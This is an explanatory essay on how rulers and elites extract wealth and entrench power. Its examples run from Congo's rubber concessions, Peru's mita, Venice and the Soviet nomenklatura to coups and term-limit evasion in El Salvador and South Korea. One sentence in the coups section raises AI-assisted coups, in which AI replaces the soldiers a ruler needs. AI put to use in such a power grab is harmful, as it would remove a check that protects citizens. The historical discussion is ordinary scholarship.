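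River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero made the same comparison at the edges of Congo's other major basins and found that most of the gaps were smaller. Migration is harder to rule out because nobody recorded who fled during the rubber years. If the most capable people had moved just across the border, the villages they left would look poorer today. Lowes and Montero calculated that such migration would have had to be very common to explain the whole gap.

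The companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with compliant ones, and Lowes and Montero think some of the new chiefs' families kept the position. That could explain why fourteen years under the companies still mattered a century later. They surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the old Anversoise border whose residents are migrants or descended from migrants. Chiefs in villages inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They were also less likely to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. But people whose families came from those villages trusted others more and were more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another when their chiefs failed them, which may have made it easier for bad chiefs to stay.

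The comparison probably understates the harm done by Leopold's rule. Villages outside the two concessions belonged to the same colony and were harmed in other ways, so the gap measures only the extra harm from living under the rubber companies. The Belgian government announced a clean break when it took over in 1908, but *After Red Rubber*, which examines incidents in the Aruwimi district from 1908 to 1914, supports historians who see much more continuity. Lowes and Montero also estimated that Congo would be about 40 per cent wealthier if none of its land had ever been in a concession. They think this figure is unlikely to be causal, because the other concessions' borders coincide with modern political boundaries.

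### Forced mining in Peru

The Spanish Crown used force to get labour for its silver mines. Under a system called the *mita*, from 1573 to 1812, it required more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. A community that could not supply its men had to pay enough silver to hire replacements. Free workers had mined the silver in the 1550s, but epidemics then killed so many people that wages rose and output fell. The Crown wanted to restore output without paying the higher wages.

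Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the boundary of the area that had to send workers. Much of that boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where the land and people on the two sides would differ even without the mita, so Dell used only a stretch across the mountains in southern Peru. The districts there had similar elevation and ethnic make-up, and records from just before 1573 show no difference in the taxes they paid. In 2001, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower in the former mita districts. Stunted growth among schoolchildren aged six to nine was about 6 percentage points more common there. The height figures are more secure because they cover about four times as many districts.

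Dell's explanation gives large landowners a protective role. The Crown kept haciendas (estates with their own workforce) out of mita districts so that landowners wouldn't compete with the mines for workers. Outside those districts, estate owners had secure title to their land and the connections to lobby for roads, which small farmers still use. Soon after the mita ended, the Peruvian republic abolished communal landholding in the old mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles. Confiscations, revolts and banditry followed. Dell argues that landowners shielded people from a highly extractive state, though they did not aim to make the masses prosperous. If so, peasants were better off where someone powerful had a private interest in limiting what the ruler took.

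Selective migration may explain some of the gap. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found that former mita districts today have 47 per cent fewer surnames than districts outside the boundary, which they attribute to historical migration. Men had good reason to flee districts where they might be sent to Potosí. If those who left were better off than those who stayed, the mita still made the districts poorer, but the descendants of the mita's original victims may have lost less on average than Dell's figure suggests.

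The Congolese and Peruvian estimates measure what some subjects' descendants still lack, not what the ruler gained. That loss can be much larger than the profit. For example, a company that takes ten working days out of fourteen gets some rubber, but the village also loses its harvest.

### Leaders' home regions

Many modern leaders can decide where public money goes. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), built a $100 million palace complex in the remote town of Gbadolite, his family's ancestral home. The town also got an airport that could take Concorde, and the country's best supply of water, electricity and medical care, which served other residents as well as Mobutu. Statistical studies have had more success in detecting spending that benefits people in a leader's home area than spending on the leader alone.

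The economists Hodler and Raschky tested whether leaders favor the regions where they were born. Places with more economic activity are brighter at night, so they used satellite images of 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009. They compared each region's brightness while a leader born there was in office with its brightness at other times, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. They also examined the years just before a leader took office, in case a region's growing prosperity had helped its politicians rise to power.

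On average, a leader's birth region was about 4 per cent brighter at night, which corresponds to about 1 per cent more output. In countries with weak political institutions, it was about 30 per cent brighter, corresponding to about 9 per cent more output. Favouritism took a few years to appear and grew faster after about twelve years in power, which leaders with a two-term limit seldom reach. The extra light disappeared after the leader left power.

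Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026), in *Regional Favoritism*, repeated this work with new data on lights and birthplaces, covering many more countries and years, and found the same pattern. The effect was again larger in undemocratic countries and where people had little schooling. The study is a useful check on the data but not an independent one, because two of its three authors also wrote the original.

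The regions are small, with about 300 per country in the sample. If a leader's home region had an average share of the economy, a 9 per cent gain there would equal about 0.03 per cent of national output, and the worldwide average effect would equal about 0.003 per cent. These figures are rough, because many leaders come from larger places and some favoured spending reaches well beyond the birth region, but they suggest that favouring a birthplace takes little from most economies.

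*Favoritism and Firms* (Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2024) found similar evidence in World Bank surveys of up to 150,000 firms in 120 low- and middle-income countries. While a leader was in office, firms near the leader's birthplace had 14 per cent higher sales and 8 per cent more employees, or 1.1 million dollars and six workers for the average firm. The gains went to firms that sell locally, such as service firms, and disappeared almost as soon as the leader left office. The firms had not become better at exporting or research, and their managers did not report easier business conditions. Asatryan and colleagues conclude that leaders were sending public money to their home regions, where people spent it on things that have to be produced nearby.

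Using a model of an economy with two regions, they then estimated that favouritism lowers a country's total output by only 0.07 per cent. The loss was small because leaders' regions were about as productive as the rest of the country, and favouritism did not shift business towards the worst firms within those regions. But this figure measures wasted output, so it leaves out money taken from one region's taxpayers and spent equally productively in another, even though those taxpayers would be worse off.

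The firm surveys also probably miss the worst favouritism. The method needs a change of leader between two surveys, which only 25 countries in the main sample had, so the estimate leaves out rulers who stayed in office throughout. The surveys exclude state-owned firms, which may be the easiest to favour.

### Roads in Kenya

Kenya's history can show how much of this depends on the political system. Each of its 41 districts had one dominant ethnic group, so spending on a district largely meant spending on that group. The country also changed between democracy and autocracy twice, each time under a sitting president. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, governed a democracy until the end of 1969 and an autocracy afterwards. Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over the autocracy in 1978 and stayed in office after democracy returned in 1992.

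Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, used archives and old maps to measure road spending and paved roads in Kenya from 1963 to 2011. Over the whole period, districts that shared the president's ethnicity received twice the road spending expected for their population and almost five times the length of paved road. Under autocracy, they received three times the average spending. Under democracy, their advantages in both spending and paved roads disappeared.

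Burgess and colleagues checked whether these were simply the places where roads were most useful. They designed an imaginary network that would connect as many people to markets as possible, and it gave the president's districts no advantage in either period. The improvement did not require a very good democracy, since they counted any year that scored −5 or above on a scale from −10 to +10 as democratic. However, the evidence comes from one country with three presidents in the period, and Kenya's democratic years coincided with other changes, including a freer press.

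Roads took about 15 per cent of Kenya's development spending, three times what the central government spent on health, education or water. In a hypothetical case where the president's group was a fifth of the population and got three times the average road spending per person, it would receive three-fifths of the road budget. Other groups would lose two-fifths of that budget, or 6 per cent of development spending. That is large enough for them to notice, but far less than 6 per cent of the economy.

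A president can also favour an ethnic group to get rich. In a model by Burgess and colleagues, the president cares only about keeping as much tax money as possible, and needs one group's support to stay in office. Spending per person on either group cannot exceed θ times the national average, so no favouritism is possible if θ is 1. The road spending suggests a θ of about 3 under autocracy and about 1 under democracy.

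In this model the president taxes everybody heavily and gives some of the money back to the favoured group. Its members stay loyal because they expect a president from the other group to treat them worse. They do better than the other group, but both groups are worse off than they would be under a government that took nothing for itself. The roads alone can't show that Kenyan presidents behaved like this, because a president who kept nothing but favoured Kikuyu or Kalenjin districts could have built the same ones.

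### Money in foreign accounts

Personal enrichment is harder to measure because the people doing it try to hide it. One way to detect it is to track foreign bank deposits when a government suddenly receives money. Oil income is a good test because governments control most of it and world events can raise it without any change in how well a country is run. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues compared oil windfalls with deposits in financial centres that specialise in secrecy. Deposits rose after windfalls, but only in countries with weak checks on the government. In oil-producing countries with autocratic rulers, about 15 per cent of the extra money went into secret accounts.

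Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, applied a similar method to World Bank aid. Their main sample was the 22 countries most dependent on this aid, where it exceeded 2 per cent of national output a year. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its output, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by 3.4 per cent. Deposits in ordinary financial centres such as Germany and France did not rise.

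Haven deposits in these countries averaged 2.2 per cent of output, so a 3.4 per cent rise was worth about 0.075 per cent of output, or 7.5 per cent of the aid. With a looser threshold, which brought in 46 countries, the estimated leakage was about 4 per cent, though the true figure could have been zero. In the seven most aid-dependent countries, it was about 15 per cent.

Bank statistics record the country where an account holder lives but not the person's name, so these deposits might not have belonged to officials. If contractors paid from the aid had been moving their profits abroad to avoid tax, haven deposits should have risen more where local contractors did more of the work, but they rose less. Deposits seemed to rise more for corrupt countries and for projects that the World Bank later judged unsatisfactory, as one would expect if officials were stealing, though most of these differences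 were not statistically significant. Wars and financial crises might also bring in aid while driving private money out, but the result remained when the three economists excluded such periods, and deposits had not started to rise before the aid arrived.

Theft by the ruling elite is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence is less direct than Leopold's shareholding. The deposits almost certainly belonged to rich people, since the poor in these countries often have no bank account. It is unknown how many of the depositors held office or were related to someone who did.

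The same windfalls can also pay for favouritism. Hodler and Raschky found that aid and oil increased the advantage of leaders' home regions in countries with weak institutions, but not in those with better ones. A ruler can put some of the new money in Switzerland and spend some on supporters, so a study that counts only one of these will miss part of the total.

The measured sums are modest compared with the whole economy. A country that receives aid worth 2 per cent of its output each year and loses 7.5 per cent of that aid loses 0.15 per cent of its output a year. The sums from oil can be much larger. If a windfall were worth 10 per cent of output, the 15 per cent diverted under an autocrat would be 1.5 per cent of output. Even the smaller share can make a few people very rich, because 0.15 per cent of a 10 billion dollar economy is 15 million dollars a year.

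The true amounts are probably higher. The deposit figures leave out houses, luxury goods and anything kept at home. They also leave out accounts held through shell companies, because the statistics assign a Swiss account to Panama if a Panamanian company owns it. Andersen and colleagues found in leaked company records, including the Panama Papers, that people in countries receiving aid set up more offshore companies when the money arrived, but the records don't show how much those companies held. Governments began pressing havens to share information in 2009, but the tighter rules may not have helped much. In public data for individual havens, the link between aid and deposits was about as strong after 2009 as before, although the estimates for these shorter periods are imprecise.

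## How ruling groups keep others out of power

Many benefits of power, such as extra spending on a leader's home region, end when the leader leaves office. A group that wants such benefits to last has to stop outsiders from taking its place, which it can do even as its own leaders change. Medieval Venice is a good case to study because lists of its parliament's members and hundreds of its merchants' contracts survive.

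### The closing of Venice's Great Council

The doge, Venice's head of state, once had nearly royal powers. Puga and Trefler found in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. Merchants who had grown rich from trade with Constantinople and the Levant then began to limit the doge's power. From 1032 doges could no longer choose their successors. After a mob killed a doge in 1172, the leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council.

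Poor merchants could enter this trade through a contract called the *colleganza*. Typically an investor in Venice put up all the money, bore any loss and took three-quarters of any profit, while a travelling merchant sold the goods abroad and kept the other quarter. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed Croatian slave, sailed for Constantinople in 1199 with 300 pounds of another man's money. By 1207 he held public office there and was investing in other people's voyages.

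Families with new wealth of this kind soon gained political influence. Puga and Trefler sorted 8,178 names from the council's lists for 1261 to 1296 into families. At the start, 21 of the 162 families held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 50 new families had entered and held 13 per cent of the seats, while 47 of the original families had none left. The Faliers, who had given Venice two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

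In Venice, wealthy families proposed four motions between 1286 and 1296 to secure their position in the Great Council. All four failed, but the families succeeded on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years could now return with 12 of the 40 votes in a smaller body that older families controlled. Joining became much harder for newcomers, and later laws made it harder still. In 1319 the council abolished the election of new members, and from 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had.

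Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model of revolt. Let *H* be the share of the population who are rich insiders and *M* the share with middling wealth who might one day have joined them. Insiders control the state's weapons, so each counts for β people in a fight. Closing the council is safe for them once

βH ≥ M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 3, so each insider has the strength of three outsiders, and that half the population is too poor to have any stake in the council. If insiders are 10 per cent of the population, their strength is 30 against 40, and a revolt would succeed. At 12.5 per cent the sides are equal, at 37.5 each, and insiders can keep outsiders off the council. Barring outsiders from trade is harder because it hurts the poor as well, so the insiders would have to match everybody else combined, which requires 25 per cent of the population. They therefore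 need to bring some of the newly rich into the council before they can bar the rest from trade.

The actual events were similar but more violent. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities hanged them in St Mark's Square. An armed rising in 1310 failed partly because a storm disrupted communication between two groups of rebels. Within weeks the nobles had created the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters, and by 1319 it had its own police force. The nobles also admitted potential opponents to the Great Council, which grew from an average of 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families in it in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. After that, the rate at which families dropped out fell from 1.2 per cent a year to 0.14 per cent.

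Historians disagree about the motive for the change in 1297. The University of Padua's *Lesson 20, held on December 01, 2022* links the change to a war emergency and a need to widen participation. It also places the later conspiracies inside the aristocracy and not among the people, though this doesn't fit Boccono. The war can explain the larger council, but it is a poor explanation for the hereditary rule that followed.

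The new nobility then took over the best trade. From the 1320s the state auctioned voyages on its galleys, which carried silk, spices and bullion, and only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which ruled out anyone in Stagnario's position. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241 to 1261, and in 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323. Of the 34 contracts that survive from 1324 to 1342, one involved a commoner.

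These numbers are small, and different notaries may have served different clients. A fairer comparison uses one notary, Felice de Merlis, who worked both before and after the new law. Commoners appeared in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and 1 of his 34 later ones. Their share fell, as expected, but chance could explain some of the fall. Commoners also kept trading in bulky goods on less profitable routes.

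Belonging to the ruling group did not guarantee wealth. None of the families admitted during the closure became important in the marriages through which nobles later pooled their money. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38 per cent of all shares in the state galleys. In 1506 one noble told his son to fix prices with the other galley operators, so that they could buy wool cheaply in Valencia and sell it at a high price in Venice. Many other nobles became poor and used their council votes to claim government jobs.

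Venice's nobles reopened their group in the 17th century, when they were short of members and could not pay for a war over Crete. They debated selling noble status and rejected the idea in principle, but let in 125 families anyway as a reward for services (Raines 1991, *Power or exclusive noble rights*). The republic survived until 1797.

### Appointments in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had abolished hereditary rank and most private property, so its rulers controlled entry to the ruling group through appointments. Party committees kept lists of important posts, such as factory director and newspaper editor, that nobody could fill without their approval. They also kept lists of people suitable for those posts. The system and the officials in it both became known as the *nomenklatura*.

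Appointments gave Joseph Stalin a way to win votes inside the Communist Party. He became general secretary in 1922, and his office helped to choose local party secretaries. These secretaries had great influence over who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the leadership. A leader who controlled appointments could therefore largely pick the voters. The party had banned organised factions in 1921, so opponents could not easily campaign together.

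Milovan Djilas, one of Yugoslavia's most powerful communists until he fell out with the party in 1954, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that communist officials had become a ruling class. They owned no factories on paper, but they decided how to use state property and who benefited from it, and Djilas thought this amounted to ownership. The benefits included country houses, cars and access to shops closed to the public. A Yugoslav court lengthened his prison sentence because of the book.

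The comparison with a class has weaknesses. A Soviet minister could not leave the ministry to a son as a Venetian noble could leave a council seat, although connections helped officials' children into universities and jobs. High rank was also dangerous under Stalin, even though the group as a whole stayed in power. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people the 1934 congress had put on the Central Committee.

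Djilas's description fits the later Soviet Union better. In 1961 Khrushchev introduced rules that required a fixed share of committee members to give up their seats at each election. His colleagues removed him in 1964, and the party dropped the quotas in 1966. Officials then stayed in their posts so long that the top leaders grew old in office.

Many members of this elite still held power after the Soviet state collapsed. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White found in *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Elite* (1996) that about three-quarters of President Boris Yeltsin's administration had come from the nomenklatura. Few other Russians had any experience of running a government, so this isn't necessarily evidence of a plot to hold on to power.

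### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

The Soviet party had seized power by force and outlawed its rivals, which helps explain why it became a closed group. The sociologist Robert Michels thought that even organisations that sincerely wanted democracy would become closed groups. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy" in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats.

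He argues that thousands of members cannot meet to settle every question, so they hand the work to full-time officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's newspapers, money and agenda. Most members don't attend meetings and are grateful that someone else does. Workers who become party officials live better than before and don't want to return to the factory. The officials come to treat the survival of the party and their own jobs as the organisation's main purpose.

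The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union described in *Union Democracy* (1956) by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. The union had two permanent parties that competed for office, and sitting leaders regularly lost. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so a defeated leader could go back to the trade without much hardship. Printers also spent a lot of time together outside work, which gave opponents a way to organise that the leaders did not control.

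Michels's law is almost always true if it means only that a few people run any large organisation. The claim that matters here is that members cannot replace those few, but the printers repeatedly replaced theirs. Lipset and his colleagues thought the printers' union was unusual, though. Leaders elsewhere usually have more to lose by leaving office, because most organisations pay their leaders far more than their members, and most states punish a fallen ruler much more harshly than a union does.

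### Political families in the US Congress

Political families do well in Congress even though voters can remove its members. A legislator's children may win because they inherited talent or ambition, or because the parent's years in office gave them a famous name and useful contacts. Only the second explanation would mean that holding power helps a family keep it.

In *Political Dynasties*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009) separated the two explanations by comparing members of the House who narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with those who narrowly lost. Someone who wins by 1 per cent probably has much the same talent and family background as someone who loses by 1 per cent, but the winner gets another term. Among members whose margin was less than 2.5 per cent, 8.2 per cent of the winners later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6 per cent of the losers.

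Those percentages represent only about 22 winners and 9 losers. Dal Bó and colleagues' second method used a larger sample and a different kind of luck. When a party does well in a state, its representatives there tend to keep their seats whatever their family is like, so the researchers used the success of a legislator's party colleagues in the same state and year to predict whether the legislator would stay in office. The estimated effect was similar, though less precise. Overall, serving more than one term roughly doubled the chance that a relative would enter Congress later.

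The study could not establish exactly what the relatives inherited. Legislators from political families were less likely to have held public office before, which makes an inherited vocation for public service less likely. They were also more likely to represent the state where they were born, where a family name and local contacts would be most useful.

Holding a seat in Congress gives a family an advantage, but a far weaker one than in Venice. More than nine in ten members of Congress have had no relative who entered before them. The share who did have one fell from 11 per cent between 1789 and 1858 to 7 per cent after 1966, and it was lower where the two main parties were evenly matched in the state legislature.

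### Why dictators fear their allies

A dictator faces threats from supporters as well as from the public. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, treats these as two problems. The *problem of authoritarian control* is how to keep the masses from rebelling. The *problem of authoritarian power-sharing* is how to maintain the agreement with the allies who help the dictator rule. No court has the power to enforce that agreement. The dictator can try to take a bigger share of power, and the allies can threaten a coup in return. If the dictator becomes strong enough, that threat is no longer credible and the allies become little more than staff.

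A ruler who uses soldiers against crowds makes the soldiers more powerful, and they may then demand more money or take over. This danger depends on rulers needing people to carry the weapons. AI could remove that need, which is one reason some writers worry about AI-assisted coups.

In Svolik's data on dictators from 1946 to 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed about 45 per cent of all dictators in the data. The median dictator lasted about three and a half years. Repression may have stopped many uprisings before they began, so these figures don't show that the public is harmless to dictators.

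Iraq's Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr tried to deal with this danger by purging his allies. He took power in a coup in 1968, and within a few years he had forced out the main officers who had carried it out with him, sending one abroad as an ambassador. He then turned on civilian politicians, who were a less immediate threat. In 1979 his deputy, Saddam Hussein, pushed him aside.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempted coups, of which 227 succeeded. They included only attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the leader, not self-coups, in which a leader seizes more power. Successful coups averaged nearly four a year and were far more common during the Cold War than after it.

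Successful coups have been more common in the 2020s than in the 2010s, but at about two a year they are still well below the average for 1950 to 2010. Between August 2020 and the end of 2025, soldiers took power at least eleven times, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso and once each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. An attempt in Benin failed in December 2025.

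### Choosing an heir

Allies have particular reason to worry when a ruler grows old, because the next ruler may not honour the bargain. If there is no heir, they may start fighting over the succession before the ruler dies. But naming an heir gives one person a strong motive to hasten the ruler's death. European monarchies suffered badly from this uncertainty. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes their successions as violent moments that brought both civil and international war.

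Inheritance by the eldest son, or *primogeniture*, deals with both dangers. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait. A king's brother is often nearly the king's age, so he may never rule unless he seizes the throne. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) tests this with data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counts monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

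| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Secure kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, in which case the stability came before the rule. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared periods within the same state, which was possible because 12 states changed their succession rule. The risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Comparing within states rules out permanent differences between them as the explanation, but a dynasty could still have adopted primogeniture just as it was gaining power over its nobles.

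A later book, summarised in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, found a similar pattern in 27 monarchies, with fewer civil wars at successions and longer-lasting dynasties. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that having more relatives of other kinds also lowered a monarch's risk of being deposed. However, *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018), which compares more than 1,000 monarchs, disputes the view that European rulers were unusually stable compared with Chinese ones.

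Primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent ruler on the throne. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, it seems to have made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, 10 still existed in 1800, and foreign enemies had conquered only one of the others. None of the 11 states that always used election or inheritance by brothers lasted that long.

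### When the ruler falls but the group stays

Rulers often fall, but the group around them frequently stays in power, as Hun Sen's did in Cambodia. Venice's nobles limited what any doge could do and kept control for centuries. The Soviet Communist Party removed Khrushchev and ruled for another 27 years. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* notes that in communist regimes the party typically stays in power for a long time while its leaders change more often.

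*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: another member of the ruling group takes over, a different group sets up a new autocracy, or elected leaders replace the old rulers. Even when the whole ruling group falls, another autocracy replaces it about half the time, and its subjects may be little better off. Coups alone created 147 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2020.

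## How leaders remove the limits on their own rule

Many of the leaders who now rule without effective limits first came to power through an election rather than a coup, then weakened the courts, parliaments and rules that could have stopped them. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) treats this weakening of limits as one phenomenon, whether it happens in a democracy or a dictatorship. The leader may close parliament overnight or spend years getting around a term limit. A slow takeover can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela.

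When a leader removes these limits suddenly and illegally, it is called a *self-coup*. In July 2021, for example, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament while soldiers blocked its gates. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. Powell and Thyne's data include more than seven attempted coups a year. The number of self-coups depends on the definition, and Goldsmith found large discrepancies among earlier datasets. Zhu (2024) uses a narrower category, the "autocoup", for leaders who manipulate institutions to stay in office longer.

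### From the courts to the term limit

A gradual takeover often starts with the courts, because judges can strike down whatever the leader does next. Friendly judges can also remove limits that voters have chosen to keep. In 2016 Bolivians voted in a referendum against letting President Evo Morales run for another term. The next year the constitutional court, whose members were sympathetic to Morales, ruled that he could run anyway because term limits violated his human rights.

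Changes to electoral rules can then keep a party in power with fewer votes. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It redrew the constituencies and changed how votes turned into seats. In 2014 its share of the vote fell to 45 per cent, but it still won two-thirds of the seats.

Leaders also try to control what voters hear. V-Dem, a research project, asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' politics. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to identify 44 countries that were moving towards autocracy. Media censorship had increased in 32 of them, repression of civil society groups had increased in 30, and electoral authorities had lost independence in 25. These figures show which methods are most common, but not the order in which leaders use them.

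A leader who expects resistance also needs control of the police and army. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure how far a dictator has turned a regime into personal rule by asking, for example, whether the dictator personally controls the security services, promotes officers for their loyalty, or has set up armed units outside the regular army. In their data, personal dictatorships rose from 23 per cent of all dictatorships in 1988 to about 40 per cent in the 2010s. Part of the rise came from the collapse of communist party regimes after 1989, which left fewer dictatorships of other kinds.

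Leaders often leave the term limit as one of the last obstacles they remove. By then they may already control the judges who would enforce it and the legislators who could change it.

### Staying past the last term

Term limits are useful for research because anyone can tell when a president has reached one. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's last permitted term ran out, and looked at what each president did.

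They counted an attempt to stay in office if the president took a formal step, such as proposing an amendment, or other concrete steps that caused serious public conflict. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba counts because he campaigned hard for an amendment and dropped it only the day before it was due in parliament. Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner does not count because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term.

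Presidents made 60 attempts to remove the limits on their own rule, and 40 succeeded. In 46 of the 60, the president had first come to power through a democratic election. None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
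| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

All 16 attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term failed. Trying to abolish the limit probably didn't in itself make success more likely. Versteeg and colleagues think that presidents tried it only when they were already powerful enough to succeed.

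Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, was the only national court to stop a president from evading term limits. Niger's court tried but failed, and courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful attempts to evade the limits. Most failed amendments met widespread popular resistance, and in Burkina Faso protesters set fire to the parliament building.

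Versteeg and colleagues conclude that building a broad protest movement may protect term limits better than relying on judges. However, their data cannot show how many presidents never tried to stay on because they expected to lose. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings admitted he had wanted to stay on but did not try because he knew he would fail. An independent court could discourage many presidents in the same way without ever ruling against one.

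In the data, presidents tried to outstay their last term on 26 per cent of occasions (60 of 234) and succeeded on 17 per cent (40 of 234). Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, report only 34 successes from the same data, which would lower the success rate to 15 per cent.

The rate varies greatly between countries. Little and Meng report that every attempt took place in an authoritarian regime or one that mixed democratic and authoritarian features. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried to stay. If two-thirds of those succeeded, about one in three presidents there outstayed their last term. For a president of such a country who is approaching the limit, one in three is a better starting estimate than 17 per cent.

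This base rate is of little use for judging other leaders. Prime ministers usually have no term limit to evade. Presidents who have already abolished theirs drop out of the data, which makes entrenchment look rarer than it is. The data also exclude leaders who lose an election or are removed in a coup before their last term ends.

Presidents who succeed in removing term limits can still lose power. Algeria's parliament abolished term limits for Abdelaziz Bouteflika in 2008, but mass protests forced him to resign in 2019.

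Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return after a break, and that the break gives rival parties time to grow stronger. This can go wrong, as it did in Russia, where Vladimir Putin stepped down in 2008 after two consecutive terms, governed as prime minister under a loyal president, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned to the presidency in 2012.

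### How El Salvador abolished term limits

When Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019, the constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. His allies held few seats in the legislature. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press lawmakers to approve a loan for his security plan, but they did not give in.

A year later his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the legislature's 84 seats, so he no longer needed soldiers to get his way there. This was exactly the two-thirds majority needed to choose the top judges. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new legislature dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and the attorney general. It later forced out judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the judiciary.

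In September 2021 the new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run again if he gave up his duties six months before the next term began. They reinterpreted a clause that earlier judges had understood as a ban on immediate re-election.

In March 2022 gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended several legal rights, and renewed it month after month. By 2025 the police and army had arrested more than 85,000 people, many without evidence of a crime. By the government's count, the murder rate fell from 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to below 2 in 2024. The fall in violence made President Nayib Bukele extremely popular.

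The governing party also changed the electoral rules eight months before the 2024 election. It cut the legislature to 60 seats and began allocating them in a way that favoured large parties. Bukele won about 85 per cent of the vote, and his party took 54 seats.

The remaining obstacle was that a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, which gave voters a chance to replace the lawmakers in between. The governing party removed this requirement in January 2025. On 31 July 2025 lawmakers abolished presidential term limits, extended the term from five years to six and ended run-off elections. They proposed and passed the changes on the same day, by 57 votes to 3.

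Nord and colleagues found that El Salvador's democracy score fell between 2019 and 2021 at a speed otherwise seen almost only in military coups. Most of that drop came before the emergency and well before term limits ended, so someone who watched only the term limit would have noticed the takeover late.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a National Assembly controlled by the opposition. Late on 3 December 2024, he went on television, accused his opponents of anti-state activities and declared martial law, the country's first in more than four decades. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

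The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could meet before soldiers cleared the building. Members climbed over the fence, and their staff blocked the doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had declared it.

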